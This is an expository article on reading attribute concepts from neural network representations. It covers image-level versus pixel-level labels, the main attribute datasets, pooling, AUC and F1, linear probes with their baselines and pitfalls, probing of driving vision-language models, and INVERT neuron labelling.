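# Reading concepts from neural network representations with image-level attribute labels

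## Representations, attributes and the two ways to label an image

Concept analysis is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to connect the numbers inside a neural network with ideas people have words for, such as "striped", "wooden" or "wearing a hat". Most of this research is on networks that take in images. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviewed more than thirty such methods and wrote that they share the aim of finding out whether, how well and in what form a network represents a given concept. Most of them need pictures in which people have already marked the concept. The two main ways to mark it are to attach a word to the whole picture and to outline the exact pixels the word applies to. Whole-picture labels are much cheaper, and they cover many properties that annotators rarely outline. They don't show where the property is, however, which causes much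 of the difficulty in using them.

### Layers, units and activation maps

An image network is a chain of layers. The first layer computes a new set of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes its own numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "toaster". A layer consists of units, also called neurons or channels. In a convolutional network, a common type of image network, each unit is a small filter that the network applies at every position of a grid laid over the image. The number it produces at a position is the unit's activation there, and the full grid of activations is its activation map. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) describe the usual expectation that each unit is activated by some visual pattern, so its map shows where in the image that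 pattern occurs. In their adapted version of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions, so it produces about 200,000 numbers for one photograph.

Those numbers are the image's representation at that layer, though usage of the term varies. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a neural representation as any function that turns an image into a single number, which in practice usually means one unit. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) ran eight standard image collections through 1,697 vision models and recorded the whole list of activations at a chosen layer. The wider sense, meaning the whole list, is more convenient because "unit" already covers the narrower one.

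Pandolfo and colleagues used the last layer before the part of the network that makes the final decision. They reasoned that early layers stay close to the geometry of the image, while later ones gradually drop information the task doesn't need.

### Why a network trained on classes might encode attributes

An ordinary classifier is trained on images that are each labelled with only a class, such as "zebra", and not with attributes such as stripes. There is still some reason to expect it to represent stripes, because it has to distinguish zebras from horses, which have much the same outline. Stripes also help with many other classes. Russakovsky and Fei-Fei, in *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets*, point to striped raccoons, tigers, butterflies, fish and watermelons, all in ImageNet, the large collection of categorised photographs on which many vision networks train.

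The argument does not apply to every attribute. A red car and a blue car are both labelled "car", so training on that class does not encourage the network to keep colour information and may slightly favour discarding it.

A network trained for another task can represent some attributes well, but may represent others less well. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, tested whether the hidden-layer outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could be used to distinguish colours and textures. Accuracy was above 93% for both. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, trained a network on about 160,000 photographs to recognise eight thousand people, without attribute labels. They then picked single units, sorted faces into high, medium and low activation, and averaged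 the faces in each group. For one unit the average face changed smoothly with gender, and for another with race. The network's top layer predicted gender and race better than the lower layers did, but was relatively weaker on hats, sunglasses and facial expressions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training task. The same person appears with and without a hat, so a layer used to identify people works better if its output doesn't depend on the hat.

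Whether a network encodes an attribute therefore probably depends on the attribute, the layer and the training task together, and it has to be measured because general arguments are not enough to establish it.

### One photograph, two kinds of label

A concept here is any property a person can name and judge present or absent in an image. Bykov and colleagues write it as a function *c* that gives 1 for an image with the concept and 0 for one without it, and add that in practice the function is a set of human judgements. Schwalbe's examples include scenes ("rainy"), objects ("person"), parts of objects ("leg") and properties of objects ("wooden", "green"). An attribute is a concept that describes a thing without naming its class, such as a colour, pattern, shape or accessory. Russakovsky and Fei-Fei call attributes visual adjectives, in contrast to visual nouns. The yes-or-no form is a simplification,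 since many birds are yellowish and a person has to decide whether to label them yellow.

An annotator can label a concept such as "yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird in two ways. An image-level label records whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. A pixel mask records which pixels belong to it, so a mask for a 500 by 500 pixel photograph holds 250,000 yes-or-no values, though the annotator produces them by tracing an outline. The image-level label can be worked out from the mask, since a single marked pixel is enough for a yes, but the mask can't be worked out from the label.

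The image-level label "yellow" is more ambiguous than "yellow belly". It is true of this photograph whether the annotator meant the belly or the leaves, and it would still be true if the bird were absent. A unit that responded only to yellow leaves would match the label.

Several kinds of label fall between the two. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object. A box around the bird excludes most of the leaves but includes some background in the corners. Annotators can also tie an attribute to one object in the scene. For the *Visual Genome* dataset, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had people describe regions of an image in short phrases. They then took "yellow" from "yellow fire hydrant" and attached it to the hydrant, which has its own box.

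Researchers sometimes deliberately discard information about which object has which attribute. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Objects, Attributes and their Associations* (2015) starts with aPascal, a set of 4,340 images with 12,695 boxed objects and 64 attributes, and merges the object and attribute labels for each image into one list. An image contains about three objects on average, so its list can include "dog", "car", "furry" and "boxy" without showing which adjective describes which object.

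### The main attribute datasets

To interpret a trained network, a researcher runs labelled images through it and compares the activations with the labels. These images, called the probe dataset, are usually not the ones the network was trained on. The conclusions a study can draw about "red" or "striped" depend heavily on the question the dataset's annotators were asked.

For ImageNet-Attribute, Russakovsky and Fei-Fei took 25 images from each of 384 ImageNet categories, 9,600 in all. The 25 attributes, according to ImageNet's *Download the Object Attributes*, are eleven colours, two patterns (spotted and striped), four shapes and eight textures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, labelled the images, and ImageNet (2010) published their instructions in notes released with the labels. Workers saw only the part of the picture inside the first bounding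 box. For a colour, they decided whether at least a quarter of the object was that colour. For any other attribute, such as round or furry, they decided whether they would describe the object as a whole that way. Every batch of images included six with known answers, and a worker who got more than two of those wrong had to start again.

Three workers judged each image, and any disagreement made the label "ambiguous". Russakovsky and Fei-Fei dropped five attributes because they lacked clear positive images. Of the labels for the remaining 20 attributes, 4% were positive, 68% negative and 28% ambiguous. A later round added a fourth worker and accepted a label if three workers agreed, which resolved almost 60% of the ambiguous labels.

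Each image has one label per attribute and no outline, so studies can treat these as image-level labels. Strictly, though, they describe a crop around an object. If the object is a grey cat in front of red curtains, the label for "red" is no, and a researcher who feeds the network the whole photograph will count a good red detector as wrong.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes taken from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups. Belly colour, for instance, has 15 options. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, drew a box around the bird and clicked on 15 body parts. Five workers marked the parts in each image, and the median of their clicks gives each part's location. Most attributes describe the colour,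 pattern or shape of one part, so an attribute's name indicates roughly where to look even though the label has no coordinates. Researchers can use the part locations to check roughly whether a network's evidence comes from the relevant part. Caltech warns that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network may have been trained on the same images that are later used to probe it.

CelebA is much larger. MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with five facial landmarks and 40 yes-or-no attributes for every image. The attributes range from "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat" to "young" and "attractive", and there are more than eight million attribute labels in total. Liu and colleagues report only that the labels came from "a professional labeling company". In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*,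 Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people relabel a sample, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes.

The Visual Attributes in the Wild dataset, from *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (Pham, Kafle and colleagues, 2021), attaches its labels to objects. It covers 620 attributes and 260,895 objects in 72,274 images. Pham and colleagues started from descriptions in two datasets that refine Visual Genome. When a description used an attribute to distinguish one object from others, they gave the others a negative label for that attribute. Human annotators then added labels until every plausible pairing of an attribute with a type of object had at least 50. Finally, Pham and colleagues extended rare attributes to related objects, such as "playing" from children to men and women.

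The result is 392,978 positive and 534,701 negative labels. They cover only about 0.6% of the possible combinations of object and attribute. The rest are blank, which means the object may or may not have the attribute. Pham and colleagues reject the common practice of treating blanks as negative labels, because most attributes do not exclude one another and a ball labeled "red" may well be shiny too.

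This dataset has pixel masks for 92% of its objects, but each mask outlines the whole object, even if the attribute applies to only part of it. Pham and colleagues mention a "black mirror" where only the frame is black, so a mask of the whole mirror would include glass that isn't black.

### From a map to one number

With a pixel mask, a researcher can lay a unit's activation map over the outlined region and measure how far the two overlap, usually by intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. An image-level label offers nothing to lay the map over. It is a single yes or no, while the map in the GoogLeNet example has 196 numbers, so the researcher has to reduce the map to one number before any comparison can start. This step is pooling. (A vision transformer, a newer type of network, can supply its summary of the image as a single vector, in which case each unit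 already gives one number.)

Average pooling takes the mean activation over all positions, and maximum pooling takes the highest. For example, a map with an activation of 19.6 at one position and zero at the other 195 has an average of 0.1, the same as a map with 0.1 everywhere, but their maxima are 19.6 and 0.1. If the attribute is a small red patch on a bird's throat, averaging may dilute the response until it disappears, while the maximum will preserve it. The maximum will also preserve a single strong accidental response in the background. For an attribute spread over most of the object, such as fur, the average uses many positions and depends less on any single one. Bykov and colleagues use the average unless they state otherwise.

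Pooling also matters when it is part of the network during training. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of GoogLeNet, one with average pooling and one with max pooling. They classified about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. When the networks also had to draw a box around the object, and any of five guesses could count, the error rates were 43.0% and 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a high average requires a response to every distinctive part of the object, while a high maximum requires a response to only one. The gap is small, though it is in the direction they predicted. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) adds that a network trained with average pooling should respond to the whole object, but also to bits of background that are close to it or tend to appear with it.

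### Scoring the match

After pooling, each image has a label and a score. The score may be one unit's pooled activation or the output of a classifier that takes many units as input. Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, is misleading for rare attributes. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 images show stripes, which matches the 4% of labels that are positive in ImageNet-Attribute. A detector that labels every image "not striped" is then right 96% of the time.

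Precision and recall avoid this. Say a detector flags 50 images as striped and is right about 30 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really have the attribute, is 30/50, or 0.6. Its recall, the share of images with the attribute that it flags, is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.67 here. The formula stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything. The detector that never answers "striped" gets zero.

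All three measures require a threshold, a score above which an image counts as flagged. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Bykov and colleagues compute it by going through every such pair:

AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher) / (all pairs).

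Suppose two images with the concept score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each image that has the concept with each one that doesn't gives four pairs. The image with the concept scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score tends to be lower when the concept is present, so the two are still related.

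The AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, so it is easy to compare across attributes. But it can make a detector of a rare concept look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 40 of them striped, a detector might rank 48 plain images highest, then all 40 striped ones, then the remaining 912 plain ones. Each striped image outranks 912 of the 960 plain ones, so the AUC is 0.95. However, the 48 highest-scoring images have no stripes, and the best F1 at any threshold is about 0.63.

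### Three questions about any attribute

Someone might predict "yellow belly" from a network's activations on bird photographs and get an AUC of 0.95. A high score on new images is fairly direct evidence that something close to the attribute is present in the representation, meaning that a person with access to the activations could recover it.

A layer's activations may contain information about an attribute that later layers give no weight, in which case the network would name the same species without it. Predicting the attribute from the activations therefore cannot show whether the network uses that information. Testing this requires changing the activations or the image and observing the output.

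A unit that seems to detect an attribute may instead respond to something that occurs with it. Yellow bellies belong to particular species, which also have characteristic beaks and outlines and tend to perch in certain trees. An image-level label applies to the whole photograph, so a unit that responds to the beak or the leaves can have nearly the same AUC as one that responds to the belly.

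## Predicting attributes from a network's activations

A score such as the 0.95 AUC for "yellow belly" usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict image labels from a trained network's activations and then tests on new images. Most probes are linear, so they can only weight the activations and add them up. The success of such a simple classifier only partly justifies the usual conclusion that the network has already done most of the processing needed to predict the label. Much of the research on probes examines where this reasoning fails.

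### The linear probe

Suppose the representation of an image is a list of numbers h₁ to hₙ. A linear probe for one attribute has a weight for each number and a constant b, and it computes the score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

In logistic regression, the most common version, a further step turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The label y is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

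average over images of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The part before the plus sign is the loss. For an image with the attribute, the loss is about 0.1 if the predicted probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The part after the plus sign is the regulariser, which penalises large weights. A representation can have thousands of entries, some of which will match the labels in a small training set by chance, and the penalty discourages the probe from relying on them. Replacing the squares with absolute values also makes many weights exactly zero, so the probe uses only a subset of the inputs.

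The weights form a vector in the representation space, and the score rises fastest when the representation moves along it. Researchers often use this vector as the attribute's concept direction.

The researcher first freezes the network, since training it along with the probe would change the network under study. The researcher then divides the labelled images into three parts. The probe learns its weights from the training images, the researcher chooses λ by scores on the validation images, and the reported score comes from test images used in neither step. Related images must stay in the same part. CelebA has about twenty photographs per celebrity, so splitting one person's photographs between parts lets a probe score well by learning that one particular face goes with glasses. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, avoided this by keeping all photographs of one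 person on the same side of the split.

The score also has to allow for base rates, meaning how common each label is. Balanced accuracy does so by averaging the share of correct answers among images with the attribute and the share among images without it. A detector that never answers "striped" gets 50% on this measure, however rare stripes are. To compare questions with different numbers of possible answers, some studies rescale the result:

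corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

With equally common answers, 60% on a five-way question and 75% on a yes-or-no question both come to 0.5.

Even a well-measured probe score means little without a baseline. The usual baselines are a probe trained on random labels, a probe on an untrained copy of the network, and a probe on the raw image. Early studies of attributes mostly lacked these baselines.

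### Attributes of categories and words from shop listings

Ozeki and Okatani's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-Level Attributes* (2014) was one of the first attempts to predict attributes from a network's activations. They used the Animals with Attributes dataset, which labels whole categories, so every photograph of a zebra counts as striped even if the stripes are out of view. They found units in a network trained on ImageNet that predicted some of the 85 attributes fairly accurately, but only visual ones.

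That difference matters because a category-level attribute is effectively a list of animals, so a network can predict it by recognising the animals, without detecting the attribute itself. The same is true of the non-visual attributes, so recognising categories can't fully explain why units matched the visual ones.

Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, found a similar divide without commissioning any labels. They took 173,175 clothing listings from the online market Etsy and treated an image as positive for an adjective if the seller had used it. They trained logistic regression probes on the activations of an ImageNet network, max-pooling those from the convolutional layers. Words such as "pink" and "floral" were easier to predict than words such as "favorite" and "free". For 100 common words, they compared the probe's accuracy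 with how often paid workers could tell which of two images the word fitted. The correlation was 0.74 for a probe on all 9,568 activations. It rose to 0.80 when they retrained the probe on the images an initial probe had classified most confidently, presumably because this removed some of the sellers' looser descriptions.

### A sparse probe of AlexNet

An early study, *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, 2015), used every layer of AlexNet at once. AlexNet, which had been trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Each unit in the fully connected layers gives a single number instead of a map. Escorcia and colleagues did not pool the activations, so each position of each activation map was a separate input, which they called a node. This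 gave about 660,000 numbers per image. The labels came from ImageNet-Attribute, which has 9,600 images and 25 attributes.

For each attribute they chose the weights that minimise

sum over images of (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ − y)², with |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ μ.

The parameter μ limits the total size of the weights. When μ is small, most weights are zero, and Escorcia and colleagues called the nodes with nonzero weights "attribute centric nodes".

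They first fitted the model to all 9,600 images and measured the AUC on those same images. The AUC became almost perfect as μ grew and levelled off at μ = 200, where the model used 1.2% of the nodes. They took this as evidence that a small number of nodes encode the attributes. The argument is weak because, with 660,000 inputs and 9,600 images, a linear model without a budget can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Even 1.2% of the nodes is about 7,900, or nearly one adjustable weight per image. A fit to shuffled labels would have shown how much of the result came from this freedom, but the paper reports none. It also describes an AUC of 51%, reached with about 3,000 nodes at μ = 10, as "quite high", although that is barely above chance.

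The test on unseen images is much better evidence. Escorcia and colleagues divided the images into five parts, trained on three, chose μ on one and tested on the last, repeating this for 15 splits. The average AUC was 89.0% on the 20 attributes used by Russakovsky and Fei-Fei, who had reached 80.8% with a non-linear classifier on hand-designed descriptions of colour, texture and shape. Most of the improvement came from textures and patterns. The average AUC for "spotted" and "striped" rose from 63.4% to 86.7%.

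On all 25 attributes, the sparse probe's lead over ordinary linear classifiers on a single layer was small:

| Attributes | All layers, sparse | 1st fully connected layer | 2nd fully connected layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (11) | 90.5% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Texture (8) | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Pattern (2) | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| Shape (4) | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
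| All 25 | 89.0% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.9% |

For patterns and shapes, a probe on one upper layer did better than the probe on all layers. Lower layers seem to help mainly with colour and texture.

All these figures may partly reflect how well a probe recognises categories. The dataset has 25 images per category, and Escorcia and colleagues don't mention keeping categories apart when they split it. If retrievers appear in both the training and test images, a probe can do well on "furry" by recognising retrievers.

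Escorcia and colleagues also found that, after correcting for layer size, more than 60% of the chosen nodes were in the three fully connected layers, though colours such as blue and orange relied more on lower layers. The corrected figure means that a node in a fully connected layer is more likely to be chosen. But those layers hold only 9,192 of the 660,000 nodes, so most of the chosen nodes may still be in the convolutional layers.

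Attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", tended to have similar weights. Escorcia and colleagues suggest that the network encodes such attributes together for efficiency. A simpler explanation is that if two attributes have similar labels across the images, two regressions on the same activations will give similar weights, regardless of how the network arranges its information.

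### Removing the chosen nodes

Escorcia and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the chosen nodes by ablating them. They set the chosen nodes for all 25 attributes to zero and measured how often the correct class was still among the network's five best guesses. Because removing any nodes may lower accuracy, they compared this with removing the same number of random nodes from each layer, repeated ten times. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the chosen nodes, and the gap was more than 20 percentage points at some values of μ. The comparison is informative only for small budgets. At μ = 100, the chosen nodes already make up about a fifth of the network and over 80% of the first two fully connected layers, and beyond that neither version can classify much.

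They also removed the nodes for a few attributes at a time. Removing those for "black", "brown" and "furry" lowered average precision by 0.50 for the indri, a black and white lemur, and by 0.38 for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but raised it slightly for bathtubs. Removing the nodes for "gray", "metallic" and "shiny" lowered it most for cranes and police vans.

These results are decent evidence that the network uses the chosen nodes, but it is less clear that it uses them because they encode attributes. AlexNet's units output zero whenever their input is negative, and Vittayakorn and colleagues note that only a handful of units in the fully connected layers tend to be active at a time. Setting an inactive node to zero has no effect. A probe can only benefit from nodes that vary between images, so random nodes are probably less active than chosen ones, and a fairer baseline would match activity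 as well as layer. Nodes that help to predict "furry" may also carry other information about dogs and lemurs, and removing the nodes would remove that information as well.

### Attributes left over in face recognition

Face-recognition systems are a harder test, because their training favors ignoring many attributes. Such a system turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, called a template or embedding, and compares two templates to decide whether the photographs show the same person. Terhörst and colleagues tested how much attribute information remains in the templates of two widely used systems, FaceNet, which uses 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, which uses 512.

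They used a small neural network with hidden layers instead of a linear probe, and trained it on the 40 attributes of CelebA and 73 attributes of Labeled Faces in the Wild, another face dataset. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all the images, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half where the classifier was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were neither. On CelebA, balanced accuracy with FaceNet's templates was 97.3% for eyeglasses and 95.4% for hats, but 77.4% for a big nose and 63.4% for an oval face.

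Changeable attributes were often easier to predict than the permanent shape of the face. Liu and colleagues had found hats and sunglasses relatively hard to predict from a network trained to identify people, and attributed this to the training task. The template results show that a network can still represent an attribute it was trained to be robust to, though they don't refute Liu and colleagues' explanation. Part of the difference between changeable and permanent attributes may come from the labels, since people disagree far more about whether a nose is big than about whether someone is wearing glasses.

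Other high scores are harder to interpret because some attributes tend to occur together. Terhörst and colleagues report that hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick. Suppose half the people in a collection are women, and 80% of the women and none of the men wear it. A classifier that detects only gender, and answers "lipstick" for every woman, would be right about all the wearers and 50 of every 60 non-wearers, a balanced accuracy of about 92%. The actual figure for lipstick from FaceNet's templates was 92.8%, so much of that accuracy may come from detecting gender.

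Terhörst and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the pattern may be too complex for the classifier or the training examples too few. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, the classifier scored only 71.6% on sunglasses, compared with 96.1% on ordinary eyeglasses, but the training set had just 74 positive examples of sunglasses.

### Random labels and probe capacity

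A flexible probe may learn the task by itself from almost any detailed input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for networks that process language. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word's representation. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

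A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Real-task accuracy alone barely distinguishes the two probes. Hewitt and Liang made the larger probe more selective by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help.

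For images, the natural equivalent of a word is a class. A researcher could mark a random half of the 200 species in CUB as positive and train a probe on that label. No visual feature would set the chosen species apart, so a high score on new photographs would mean that the probe had recognised species and memorised which ones were positive. If a probe for "yellow belly" scored only slightly higher, its score would be little evidence that the network represents yellow bellies.

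Shuffling labels image by image is a much weaker control, because no probe, whatever its capacity, can predict random labels for unseen images better than chance. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports control accuracies of between 5% and 26% for its probes of a vision-language model after randomly shuffling the labels, and takes this as support for the probes. But a low score on this control mostly confirms that the test images are separate from the training images.

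*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike real language, because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure the probe alone.

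### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Another comparison keeps the labels but replaces the network with an untrained copy that has random weights. If the probe does equally well, training didn't create the information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) trained probes to predict where a brain scan was made, using scans from 546 people at six hospitals and universities, with one label for each whole scan. On the corrected scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.948 on the last stage of a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.956 on an untrained copy. Probes given the scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values and not passed through any network, scored 0.95.

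Without the controls, the result would have seemed to reveal something about pretraining. The same caution applies to predicting colour in photographs, because the average pixel colour already predicts much of it. Rahbar's study also shows why relying on a single split is risky. For sex, age and diagnosis, it made 30 comparisons between a pretrained network and the untrained one. The pretrained network led by at least 0.05 in five comparisons on one split, but in only one when the results were averaged over 50 splits.

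Linear probes do well on random networks because each unit computes some arbitrary function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different functions can approximate almost any smooth target. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this in a simulation where a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

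Real vision networks are narrow enough that training still improves a probe's predictions. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with people and animals at known positions, then predicted those positions from the activations of DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels. The probe explained 88% of the variation in position, against 33% for an untrained copy of the network. However, both probes used the same regularisation strength, and because the untrained network's activations vary much less, the same penalty on weights restricted its probe far more. When they tuned the strength for each network, the figures rose to 91% and 66%, so training helped less than half as much as it had first appeared to.

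### How much of the representation an attribute takes up

An attribute can be easy to predict and still be a minor part of the representation. Suppose a layer has 100 units that vary equally and independently, and one of them matches the "striped" label exactly. A probe that uses this unit predicts the label perfectly, but stripes account for only 1% of the variation in the layer.

To measure this share, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe and predicted the activations from the labels. On CelebA, all 40 attributes together explained about 17% of the variation in DINOv3's summary vector and 19% in that of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The maximum is below 100% because a linear prediction from 40 labels can vary in at most 40 independent directions. The trained networks reached 28% to 36% of that maximum, depending on the network and the type of pooling, and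 untrained copies reached 7% to 11%.

Training therefore gives these attributes more weight, but most of the representation concerns something else. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that the part a probe ignores may determine how the network handles unfamiliar images, and their probes became less accurate when they switched to another drawing style. An attribute with a small share can still be important, because a rare attribute can explain only a little of the variation even if the network depends on it whenever it appears.

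### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Models that answer questions provide the clearest evidence that available information can go unused. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models, all small enough to run on a car's computer. In each, a vision encoder turns the image into one vector per patch, a projector converts these vectors, and a language model uses the converted vectors to answer a question in words.

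The images came from a driving simulator, in sets that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. The background therefore could not give the answer away. For most concepts, Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes on eight simulated maps and tested them on another, with 50 test images per answer at each distance. They also asked the models directly. These are some of the results at a distance of five metres:

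| Model and question | Model's answer | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL: is there a traffic barrel? | 100.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Ovis2.5: which blinker is on? | 100.0% | 57.7% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5: which blinker is on? | 50.0% | 53.9% | 99.9% |
| Ovis2.5: which way is the bicycle moving? | 49.0% | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL: which way is the pedestrian walking? | 45.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |

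InternVL3.5's answers to the blinker question were no better than chance, while a linear probe on the vector that produces those answers was almost always right. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. When the probe also does poorly, as with the walking pedestrian, they call it a perceptual failure. The vocabulary may partly explain some cognitive failures, because the models answer with the single most probable word fragment, and variants such as "tw" can take probability away from "two".

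Ovis2.5's results for the blinker show how a probe can miss information. The language model answered perfectly and receives the image only through the vision encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the answer. The probe on the encoder performed poorly because Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches, which removes the difference between left and right. When they averaged the two sides separately, corrected accuracy rose to about 85%. Averaging may also explain some of the decline they found with distance, since a barrel 30 metres away covers only about 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, so it contributes to few patches.

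To test whether the models use the directions that the probes found, Theodoridis and colleagues steered the models by adding or subtracting these directions inside the network, then asked for a description of the scene. Concept activation vectors and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) also go from reading a concept to testing its effect on the output. When steering targeted the presence of a pedestrian or barrel, the description changed as intended in at least 94% of valid cases for every model, under a generous criterion that required success in only one of five settings. Steering was much less effective for counting pedestrians in DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving. The model answered 83.4% of the counting questions correctly and a probe on its last layer reached 82.2%, but steering changed the count in only 3 of 38 descriptions. The direction may matter more than this suggests, because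 the model often gave a stock sentence about the car driving slowly, and Theodoridis and colleagues had not searched thoroughly for the best settings.

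## Naming single neurons from labelled images

A probe combines many units to predict a given concept. A researcher can also start with a single unit, treat its activation as a classifier, and label the unit with the concept it detects best, such as "box" or "truck". This method has no weights to train, so a flexible probe can't inflate the score, but trying many candidate labels still can, because the best one will fit fairly well by chance.

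### How INVERT searches for a label

Bykov and colleagues call their method INVERT, short for Inverse Recognition. Their main probe dataset was the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so they could add 473 broader categories, such as "truck" and "motor vehicle", without labelling any more images. This gave them 1,473 basic concepts.

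For each unit, INVERT goes through these steps:

1. Average the unit's activation map, so that every image has one score.
2. Compute the AUC of that score for every concept and for its negation, such as "not a truck".
3. Keep the few best, for example three.
4. Join each of these to every concept and every negated concept with AND or OR. Compute the AUC of all the new formulas and keep the best three.
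5. Repeat step 4 until the formulas have the chosen length, then return the one with the highest AUC.

This is a beam search, and the number of candidates it keeps is the beam size. With 1,473 concepts and a beam size of three, each round of step 4 scores 17,676 formulas. An exhaustive search would have to score about 100 billion formulas of three concepts.

With this shortcut, the search drops any concept that does poorly alone, even if it belongs in the best combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, studied a related method that matches units to pixel masks. They designed an algorithm that always finds the best formula, and found that beam search missed it in 10% to 40% of cases when concepts overlapped. The rate may be different for INVERT, which uses AUC and image-level labels.

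INVERT also lets the researcher set a minimum share of images that a formula must be true of. At steps 3 and 4, it discards any formula below that minimum. By default there is no minimum, and the maximum share is half the dataset.

### Neuron 88 and the width of a label

The minimum share can change a label considerably. For neuron 88 in the last pooling layer of ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier, Bykov and colleagues give three formulas of length three:

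| Minimum share | Best formula | Actual share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest setting | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The narrowest formula covers three classes, or 150 images. The broadest covers about 800 images, and its AUC is lower because many of those vehicles activate the unit only weakly. Bykov and colleagues found the same trade-off in 50 random units from each of four networks. With no minimum share, a single class usually had the highest AUC.

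All three formulas are reasonable descriptions of neuron 88, and the choice between them depends on the minimum share that the researcher sets. A label of this kind is hard to interpret unless that share is reported with it.

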